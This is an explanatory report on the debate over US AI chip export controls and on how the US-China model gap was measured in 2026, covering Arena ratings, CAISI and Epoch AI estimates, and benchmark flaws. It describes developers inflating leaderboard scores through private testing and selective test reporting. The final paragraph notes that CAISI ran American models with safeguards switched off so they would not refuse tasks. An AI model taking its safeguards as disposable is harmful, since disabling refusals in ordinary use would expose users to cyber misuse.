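# The debate over US chip export controls after the AI Index 2026 reported a closed US-China gap

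## What the United States controls, and what was argued in April 2026

The United States restricts the sale to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and of the machines used to make them. The policy took its present shape in October 2022. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, says the policy aims to keep the American lead in chips and AI while slowing China's development of rival capabilities, including in defence and intelligence. In April 2026 Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report on the field, found that the best American AI models had almost lost their lead over the best Chinese ones. Chinese developers had apparently caught up while the restrictions were in force, and both opponents and supporters of the controls could cite this in support of their position.

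### Why AI needs special chips

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and running it consists mostly of multiplying and adding them. An ordinary processor does a few of these operations at a time, while an AI chip does enormous numbers of them at once. Most AI chips are graphics processing units, which the American company Nvidia first sold for computer games. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) dates the company's turn to AI to 2012, when researchers in Toronto used its chips to build an image-recognition program called AlexNet. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that supplies data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle.

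Older or general-purpose chips can do the same work, but *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), put the cost of using them at tens to thousands of times more. Chip controls therefore make computing power, or "compute", scarcer and more expensive for the targeted country, but they do not make AI impossible.

Developers need compute for training and inference. CSET's *Why AI Chips Matter* defines training as building a model by having it learn from a large set of data. Inference is running the finished model on new data. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working as one machine, so the speed of the links between them matters a great deal. Each use of the model takes far less compute, but inference continues for as long as people use the model, and memory speed often limits how fast it runs. A chip too slow for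 serious training can still be very good at inference, which is why Nvidia's H20, a chip with reduced capabilities made for the Chinese market, became a subject of debate.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that the compute used to train a leading model has also grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. At that rate, a developer with a fixed stock of chips would quickly fall behind unless it found ways to do more with them.

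### Two layers of control

The United States restricts exports of both finished AI chips and the equipment used to make them. Nvidia and AMD design AI chips in the United States, and the US government decides which of them Chinese customers may buy. Chinese companies can design their own, as the telecoms and electronics company Huawei does with its Ascend family, but making them in quantity takes equipment that Chinese firms mostly cannot yet build.

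Lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light, matter most. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the newest kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and it has never sold one to China. Chinese plants make their most advanced chips with the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which print through a film of water. The plants print a single layer in several passes to get fine enough detail. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that the repeated passes severely reduce the share of usable chips and drive up the cost of each one.

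A ban on American chips alone would give Chinese chipmakers a captive market, and the limits on chipmaking machines are meant to stop them from supplying it. But those limits fall well short of an embargo. American firms exported $4.2 billion of chipmaking equipment to China in 2024, down from $6.8 billion in 2021, according to trade data cited by the Congressional Research Service. Those figures exclude sales through third countries.

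### The legal tools

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. In 2022, BIS cut off China's supply of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips.

An export licence is the government's permission for a sale that the rules otherwise forbid. Officials refuse applications under a "presumption of denial" unless the applicant can show good reason, whereas "case-by-case review" starts with no presumed answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved one class of chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. An exporter of Nvidia's H200, which the rule gives as an example, must now certify, among other things, that its shipments to China will not exceed half of its shipments to US customers.

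Whether a chip needs a licence depends on technical thresholds. The main one is for "total processing performance", roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Thresholds give chipmakers a reason to design products that fall just below them. After the 2022 rule, Nvidia produced the A800, a version of the A100 whose links to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, and the H800, a similarly reduced version of the H100. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

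The Entity List names foreign companies and people to whom nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. Huawei is the best-known entry. The list covers only the firms, and the parts of firms, that it names. For example, when Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in 2020, BIS did not list Honor, which went back to licensing American technology.

The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. In 2020 BIS applied it to chips for the Chinese company Huawei, so the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which uses American tools, could no longer make them without US permission.

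### From October 2022 to January 2026

The Congressional Research Service sets out most of these steps, and ABC News the last two:

- October 2022: BIS required licences for advanced AI chips and for the equipment to make them.
- October 2023: BIS extended the chip controls to the A800 and H800.
- December 2024: BIS added HBM and more types of chipmaking equipment, widened the foreign direct product rule and put 140 more names on the Entity List.
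- January 2025: The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system intended to stop China from getting American compute through third countries.
- April 2025: The Trump administration required a licence for the H20.
- May 2025: BIS withdrew the Diffusion Rule and warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips would violate American controls.
- August 2025: BIS approved sales of the H20, with 15 percent of the proceeds going to the US government.
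- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the government.
- January 2026: BIS issued the rule on case-by-case review of H200-class chips.

Chip policy tightened for two and a half years and then loosened. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the January rule in the bureau's announcement, saying controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". By the spring of 2026, the executive branch was allowing exports of better chips while members of Congress were trying to restrict exports of more machines. Whether the controls worked depends on the rule and the period. For example, the January 2026 rule can have contributed very little to a model that ranked near the top in March 2026.

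### April 2026

On 2 April Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would bar sales of DUV immersion machines to China and press allied countries to do the same. *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from Sen. Andy Kim's office, announced a Senate version the same day, with Democratic leader Chuck Schumer among its cosponsors.

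Stanford published the AI Index on 13 April. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), written for the institute that produces the report, stated that Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent as of March. The Chinese press covered the finding immediately. Caixin published *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) the next day. In China Daily, *Report affirms China's AI rise* (Cheng, 2026) quoted the Index's phrase that the gap had "effectively closed" and called this a turning point.

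The bill came eleven days before the Index, so the finding did not cause it, and the sponsors' arguments do not depend on how well Chinese models score. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), released by Rep. Michael Baumgartner's office on 2 April, the sponsors argued that allied countries had not matched American limits on chipmaking machines and that China was using the gap to buy them. They also complained that American weapons systems contained older chips made in China.

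On 16 April the House Select Committee on China held a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". In written testimony, Chan reproduced a chart from the Index, published three days earlier, but wrote that Chinese models trail American ones "by several months or more". The same day, Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported that a new draft of the MATCH Act was narrower than the original but kept the countrywide restriction on DUV immersion machines.

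The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, along with several others. The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) called the session the largest on export controls in the history of Congress. One of the other bills would require the State Department to report on the "impact and effectiveness" of the semiconductor controls on China. China's Ministry of Commerce responded that the legislation would "severely disrupt" global supply chains, according to The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China’s chip equipment*.

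Two days after the vote, DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model, which was adapted to run on Huawei chips. Reuters' *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips* (2026) contrasted this with the company's earlier reliance on Nvidia, and Gordon's *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (2026) noted Huawei's promise of "full support". Within two weeks, a small gap in model scores and a prominent Chinese model adapted to Chinese hardware had both entered the debate.

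### Three readings

One reading is that the small gap shows the controls have failed or backfired. Kahn (2025), in *Trump's restrictions on Nvidia's China sales may not be enough*, raised this doubt before the Index appeared, within days of the H20 cutoff. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argued in February that strict controls might be ineffective while shutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. That argument relied on the claim that AI progress had reached a plateau, which is hard to reconcile with the Index. Lynch reports that the success rate of AI agents on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks, rose from 20 to 77.3 percent in about a year.

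A more specific criticism is that the controls backfired. CuencaHighLife's *The coming tsunami of Chinese AI*, a commentary that followed the V4 release, argues that they forced Chinese developers onto Chinese chips and gave Huawei a near-monopoly in China. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* claims, more mildly, that the controls sped up Chinese investment and workarounds. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) goes further. It rejects the premise that AI is a race with a finish line and argues that what counts is how widely an economy uses the technology.

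If the controls simply failed, Chinese models should be no further behind than they would have been without them, on hard tests as well as in popularity rankings, and Chinese developers should not be short of compute. If the controls backfired, Chinese buyers should have moved to Huawei because of the American cutoffs, and Huawei should be able to supply enough good chips to replace what they lost. Cause is difficult to establish. In 2014, years before the controls, China set itself the goal of a world-leading chip industry by 2030, so rising investment alone does not prove that the controls backfired. Chan argues that American restrictions from the first Trump administration onwards "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". Because this is a claim about speed, it can be tested only against the timing and scale of what Chinese firms did.

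Supporters of the MATCH Act say the controls have gaps and need tightening. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*, committee chair John Moolenaar welcomed the April vote, saying it would make it harder for Beijing to "exploit gaps in our system". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute endorsed the bill on similar grounds. David Feith, in a piece published by the Hudson Institute, also criticizes the administration's chip policy, which he thinks has become less clear since the administration blocked the H20.

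A good deal of evidence on the record supports this view. The Congressional Research Service cites a leading Chinese memory maker that could still buy American equipment because BIS had never listed it, and firms that BIS accused of passing controlled machines to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. Senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chip smuggling on 3 December 2026.

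But a list of leaks does not show that leaks explain the quality of Chinese models. That would require tracing much of the models' performance to American or allied inputs: smuggled or rented chips, imported machines, or the outputs of American models. If leaks are the explanation, Chinese chip production should also stall where the limits on machines hold. A leading Chinese model trained entirely on Chinese chips, made in plants that no longer needed foreign tools, would be strong evidence against this explanation.

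Others deny that the gap is small. Chan sees "a clear lead" for American models across a wide range of benchmarks, and the Council on Foreign Relations considers China's chip shortfall large enough to justify keeping the controls. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. If this view is right, the 2.7 percent figure results from the choice of test. Other tests should show a wider gap, especially on long and difficult tasks, and the gap should grow as American companies use more compute.

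Even a wide gap would not prove that the controls caused it. Chan attributes the shortage of compute in Chinese laboratories partly to export controls and partly to money. Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI investors, plans to spend about $53 billion over three years, whereas Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chan also thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term and may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer run, two positions that the April debate tended to keep separate.

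## How the AI Index measured a gap of 2.7 percent

The figure of 2.7 percent comes from a single leaderboard, Arena, which ranks AI models by asking members of the public which of two answers they prefer. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), uses Arena scores exported in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview from TikTok's owner ByteDance, had 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7 percent of 1,464. The percentage compares scores based on people's preferences, not shares of questions answered correctly or tasks completed.

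### From votes to scores

Zheng, Sheng and colleagues launched the site in May 2023 (*Chatbot Arena*, 2023). A visitor types a question or request and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie, and only then learns which models wrote them. By 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

Counting wins alone would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena first dealt with this by using Elo ratings, the chess system, which adjusts both players' scores after every game. These ratings never settle, because the latest games keep moving them. In December 2023 LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, announced a switch to the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that finds the set of scores that best predicts all the votes together. Its post *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported much more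 stable ratings as a result.

The scores still work like chess ratings. If one model leads another by *d* points, voters should prefer it at this rate:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

When two models have equal scores, voters should prefer each one 50 percent of the time. With a lead of 400 points, the higher-scoring model should be preferred about 91 percent of the time, or odds of ten to one. The Index reported a lead of 39 points for the American model, so voters should prefer it about 55.6 percent of the time, since 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)) is about 0.556. In February 2025, OpenAI's o1 had 1,405 points and DeepSeek-R1 had 1,400, a lead that gives o1 an expected rate of 50.7 percent.

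### Why the percentage means little

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the level of the scores is arbitrary. Arena multiplies its raw results by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they resemble chess ratings. In a technical note, it calls this "a purely cosmetic transformation".

The percentage gap depends on where Arena sets zero, which is a convention, as it is on the Celsius scale. Arena now adds 1,000 points to every score. If it added another 1,000, Claude would have 2,503 and ByteDance's model 2,464. The gap would still be 39 points, and voters would still prefer Claude 55.6 percent of the time, but the gap would be only 1.6 percent of ByteDance's score. If Arena added nothing, it would be 8.4 percent.

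Many press reports repeated the percentage, and some compared it with figures in a different unit. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put the gap at 2.7 percent, "down from 17.5-31.6 percentage points in May 2023". Those earlier numbers come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), which compared the best American and Chinese results on four tests with fixed answers or automatic checks:

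| Test | Subject | Gap at end of 2023 (percentage points) | Gap at end of 2024 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU | Expert questions with images | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 31.6 | 3.7 |

A gap of 17.5 percentage points on MMLU means that the American model answered 17.5 more questions per hundred correctly. That figure can't be converted into a percentage of an Arena score. The Next Web also misdated the test gaps to May 2023 instead of the end of that year, and left out the smallest, 13.5 points. The same Stanford report put the Arena gap in January 2024 at 9.26 percent, which was already smaller than the gap on any of the four tests at about the same time. Comparing a 31.6-point test gap with a 2.7 percent Arena gap makes the Chinese advance look more dramatic than either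 measure does alone.

Tests can also stop separating models once the best ones get nearly everything right. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were about 1 percent apart on MMLU but 9 percent apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version. A gap of 0.3 points on MMLU may therefore understate the difference in ability.

### How the gap has moved

Arena scores show a large Chinese advance since 2023. In May 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000 (Rogelberg, 2026, *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*). Under the Arena rating formula, a 300-point lead means voters prefer the stronger model about 85 percent of the time.

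Nearly all of this narrowing had happened by February 2025, two months before the H20 cutoff, so the cutoff cannot have caused it. Over the following year the gap grew from 5 points to 39, yet the AI Index 2026 called it "effectively closed". The phrase fits the change since 2023 much better than the change since early 2025.

The size of the gap in February 2025 is uncertain. The 2025 edition put it at 23 points, with a Google model on 1,385 and DeepSeek's on 1,362. The 2026 edition puts it at 5 points, with OpenAI's o1 in the lead. The later edition used scores corrected for the style of the answers, which may explain the difference. The gap in March 2026 was wider than either figure.

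The gap has changed a good deal since March. On 7 September 2026, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena by the Chinese technology site IT之家, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 1,507 points and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 1,489. Claude's lead was 18 points, or an expected win rate of 52.6 percent. IT之家 reported that by 23 November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, while Kimi K3 had 1,488 and had slipped from 12th place to 22nd. The gap was back at 39 points, mostly because Google had released a stronger model. It was now 2.6 percent instead of 2.7 because Kimi K3 had a higher score than ByteDance's model did in March.

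Chance is unlikely to explain a difference of this size between models with thousands of votes. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, which copies Arena's data, lists late-October 95 percent confidence intervals of 1,518 to 1,537 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 1,483 to 1,492 for Kimi K3, which do not overlap. A lead of 5 points, like the one in February 2025, is close to a tie.

### Private testing and unequal data

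The Index warns that Arena scores may partly reflect how well a company has adapted its models to the site. It cites *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) as evidence. The paper examined about two million votes on 243 models and found that some companies could privately test many versions of a model on Arena and publish only the best score. Meta, for example, had 27 versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025.

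Every score contains some luck, so the highest of several scores is on average too high. To see how much this mattered, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. They also submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. That 38-point difference is almost the same as the American lead in the Index.

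These experiments used few votes and had margins of error of roughly 20 points or more. The leading model in September 2026 had a margin of 5 points, so luck matters less at the top of the board. A company can still gain by testing versions that really differ and choosing the one voters like best. The researchers' simulations suggest the gain can be large, but the paper gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

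Testing on Arena also gives companies examples of what its users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2 percent of this data and OpenAI 20.4 percent. A group of 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had together received 29.7 percent. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 percent increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena-style questions, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The model improved little on other tasks.

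If anything, private testing and unequal data probably made the American lead on Arena look larger than it was, because most of the companies that benefited were American and many of the best Chinese models at the time were open-weight. It is harder to say whether this was still true in March 2026, since ByteDance's model was not open-weight and Chinese companies may also have learned to use private testing. Arena's *FAQ* still describes tests of unreleased models under codenames, and a score appears on the public board only if the company chooses to release that model.

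Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, as the paper discloses. Arena, then called LMArena, made some of its methods easier to check by publishing the code that calculates its rankings. The code includes a correction for models with fewer votes, but this does not solve the problem of companies choosing which scores to publish.

### What voters can and cannot judge

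Votes capture things that are hard to test with an answer key, such as whether an explanation is clear or a letter has the right tone. The questions also come from real users, so a company cannot simply memorise the answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang et al.) found that public votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

But voters also like long and neatly formatted answers. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added the length of each answer and its use of headings, bold type and lists to the calculation, to separate the effect of style from the strength of the model. Length had the largest effect. After the correction, small models such as GPT-4o-mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The Index used corrected scores, so differences in length and formatting should explain little of the 39 points. The correction is imperfect because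 some answers are longer for good reason, such as to show the steps of a calculation.

A single ranking also averages the preferences of people who want different things. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) criticises such leaderboards for assuming that all users share the same preferences. A programmer and someone asking for a recipe may rank the same two models in opposite orders.

For the export-control debate, Arena's largest limitation is the kind of question its users ask. Arena introduces its text leaderboard with the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" If two models answer an ordinary question well, voters will split almost evenly, even if one model is far better at writing a large program or working for hours without help. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, not how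 models perform in long tasks with real consequences. American officials worry about military and intelligence uses, for which everyday chat is a poor guide. Other researchers have used harder tests to estimate the Chinese lag in months. Stanford HAI warns that users may not prefer the correct answer, and treats Arena as a complement to other tests.

### Faulty questions in other tests

Those other tests have problems too. The Index reports that the share of invalid questions ranges from 2 percent on a mathematics section of MMLU to 42 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It cites Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, but appears to have misread the paper's counts of faulty questions as percentages. The researchers used statistics to pick out 50 suspicious questions from each of nine tests, and experts then checked them.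 Any count out of 50 gives an even percentage, yet the Index's chart includes 9, 23 and 31 percent. Forty-two out of 50 is 84 percent, the highest rate in the paper.

Even the 84 percent applies only to questions that already looked suspicious. For GSM8K as a whole, Truong and colleagues cite an estimate of about 5 percent. They found a rate of about 30 percent among the first 100 questions, but nearly all of those were grading problems. On one question, the automatic grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00".

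Faulty test questions do not affect the 2.7 percent gap, because Arena has no answer key, but they can change how American and Chinese models compare on other tests. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before researchers revised the questions and second from the top afterwards.

### Money, models and data centres

The Index also compares the resources behind the models, where the American lead is much larger. Rogelberg reports that private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. Commentators often cite this ratio alongside the 2.7 percent gap as evidence that Chinese developers achieve nearly the same results for a small fraction of the money.

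The investment figures cannot support that conclusion. The Next Web notes the Index's caveat that the figures probably understate Chinese spending, because databases of private capital do not include state-backed funds. The figures also seem to omit much of what large companies spend from their own money. Alibaba alone plans to spend nearly $18 billion a year, more than the Index's total for all of China.

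American organisations produced 50 notable AI models in 2025. Chinese organisations produced 30, twice as many as the year before. The United States had 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. Data centres are closer than models to what the chip controls are meant to limit, but counting them does not measure how many AI chips they contain or how powerful those chips are.

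## How many months Chinese models are behind

Another measure of the gap is how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. Most 2026 estimates based on a broad set of tests put this lag at four to eight months, although Arena's voters could barely separate the top models. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this lag the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap, which is the time Chinese developers will need to reach today's American level, is harder to estimate because it depends on a forecast.

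### From test scores to a date

Models are good at different things, and developers publish results on different tests, so raw scores are hard to compare. Item response theory, a statistical method devised for school and psychological exams, deals with this by estimating how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, applies it with AI models as the students and test tasks as the questions. The chance that a model solves a task is:

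chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *δ* is the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the model succeeds half the time. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. A model that solves 60 percent of a hard test can therefore rank above one that solves 80 percent of an easy test.

On CAISI's scale, as on Arena's, 400 extra points multiply the odds by ten, but here they are the odds of solving a task. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. That 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high, so it should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving.

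Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a similar method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but with each test's overall score instead of results on single questions. It also estimates how sharply scores on each test rise with ability.

The last step is to find when the best American model had the Chinese model's score. Scores rarely match exactly, because companies release models months apart. For example, Epoch AI gives 151.6 points to Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, has 153.5. The lag is about eight months if counted from GPT-5, or five if counted from Gemini 3 Pro. Analysts can also draw a smooth trend line through each country's best models and measure the time between the two lines.

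### How the choice of line changes the answer

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, came out on 16 July 2026 and shows how much these choices matter. scaling01 calculated the model's lag on the ECI, where it had a preliminary score of 155.5, and on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models.

| Index | How the lag is counted | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Back to the nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
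| Artificial Analysis | Between trend lines | 2.9 |
| ECI | Back to the nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| ECI | Between trend lines | 6.1 |
| ECI | Forward, until a Chinese model matches Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 11 |

The choice of index affects the estimated gap more than the choice of trend line. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese models do well on them. scaling01 treats that index as a measure of everyday usefulness and trusts the ECI more for general ability. If current trends continue, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but never catch up on the ECI.

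Trend lines have the advantage that one unusual model barely moves them, but this also makes them slow to reflect a real leap. Kimi K3 was almost twice the size of DeepSeek's V4, so a trend line may understate it, though scaling01 doubts that size alone would break the trend.

Developers can shorten the apparent lag by choosing which tests to publish. Moonshot reported results on 35 tests, and its Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. The list had no tests of cyber skills or handling very long documents, and little serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

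### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model adapted to run on Huawei chips, on nine benchmarks covering cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI published the results on 1 May and concluded that the model was about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

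Two of the nine tests were held out, meaning developers could not have trained on the questions. One was ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set of abstract puzzles, which a few outside parties may have seen. The other was PortBench, CAISI's own test, in which a model rewrites a working program in another programming language.

| Test | Availability | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
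| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Held out | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | Held out | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience (expert science) | Public | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
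| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 99% | 94% | 96% |

DeepSeek was 33 and 34 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the held-out tests, but no more than 7 points behind on six of the seven public ones. Training the model to do well on well-known tests could explain part of this difference, but not all of it, because the widest gap was on the public hacking test. DeepSeek was 39 points behind there, though CAISI estimated its score from part of the test. Some of the tests with small gaps are also too easy to separate the leading models, all three of which scored above 90 percent on every mathematics test.

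The finding that DeepSeek was level with GPT-5 depends heavily on the harder tests. When CAISI evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025, it also published scores for GPT-5. The DeepSeek evaluation reused four of those tests, and DeepSeek beat GPT-5's earlier score on all four, including by 74 percent to 63 on SWE-Bench Verified and 90 to 87 on GPQA. The comparison is rough because CAISI may have changed its set-up in between, but it suggests that the lag would have been shorter on those tests alone.

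CAISI counts each of the five fields equally. Abstract reasoning and cyber skills had one test each in this evaluation, so each of those tests counted for as much as the three mathematics tests together. Because DeepSeek did badly on both, this weighting makes it look further behind than it would if every test counted equally.

CAISI also compared costs, looking for an American model that was neither significantly worse than DeepSeek on public tests nor significantly more expensive per token, the unit of text by which companies charge. Only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. It scored 749 on CAISI's ability scale, while DeepSeek scored 800. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of the seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent more. The comparison used the developers' list prices and included only tasks that both models solved.

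DeepSeek was only modestly cheaper than an American model of similar ability. The much larger savings that commentators often mention come from comparing Chinese models with the strongest American ones, which can do more.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the best open-weight model at that time and found its overall ability similar to GPT-5.2's. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, so the lag was about six months. On cyber skills, GLM-5.2 was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was then a little over four months old.

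CAISI had changed its tests, so the fall in the gap from eight months to six may not reflect rapid progress. The new assessment had no test of abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek's weakest fields. On PortBench, the remaining held-out test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 43.8, a difference well within the margin of error. GLM-5.2 did better on the hacking challenges, with 39 percent to DeepSeek's 32.

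Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a test Z.ai had never seen. As with DeepSeek, the developer's claim was more accurate on public tests.

### Epoch AI's average of seven months

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. For each day in that period, Epoch took the score of the best Chinese model available and measured how long it had been since the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The 14-month maximum came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

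Epoch is not part of the US government and uses different tests, so its average is good support for CAISI's estimates. It also shows that a lag of six to eight months in the spring of 2026 was not unusual. By this measure, Chinese developers had kept pace with US progress but had not caught up.

Epoch AI also measures the gap between open-weight and closed models, which is easy to confuse with the gap between Chinese and American ones. It found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The two comparisons overlap because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the strongest American ones are closed. But the open-weight group also includes American models, and it excludes closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

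The rule for catching up is also more generous. Epoch repeatedly recalculated the scores from random samples of its data and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open model's main score had to be strictly higher, the average lag would be six months. The four-month figure is therefore not evidence that the Chinese lag fell from seven months to four.

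### Objections to CAISI's tests

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department, the same department that writes the export controls. CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models cover more than ability. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking also measured how often the model agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. When NIST announced CAISI's first test of DeepSeek's models, it put the criticism in the title, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

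It is unclear which result the government would prefer, though, since a wide gap could suggest that the controls work and a narrow one could help officials argue for stricter controls. CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese developers. Its first evaluation found that DeepSeek's models lagged on cost, but in 2026 it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its American counterpart on most tests. It also tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and the scores would have been 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

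The held-out tests are harder to defend because outsiders cannot inspect PortBench's tasks or repeat the test, and CAISI has published only a short description of it. But publishing the tasks would let developers train on them. DeepSeek also did badly on ARC-AGI-2, which comes from an independent foundation. To check that it was running the models properly, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's and Z.ai's own results on GPQA.

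CAISI's choice of comparisons also affects the result. In the cost comparison, CAISI used one small OpenAI model to represent the whole American industry. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, it tested leading American models with some safeguards switched off so that they would not refuse tasks, and the public cannot use those versions. This is reasonable for measuring what a country's developers can build, but it overstates what ordinary customers can get from the models, especially for cyber work.

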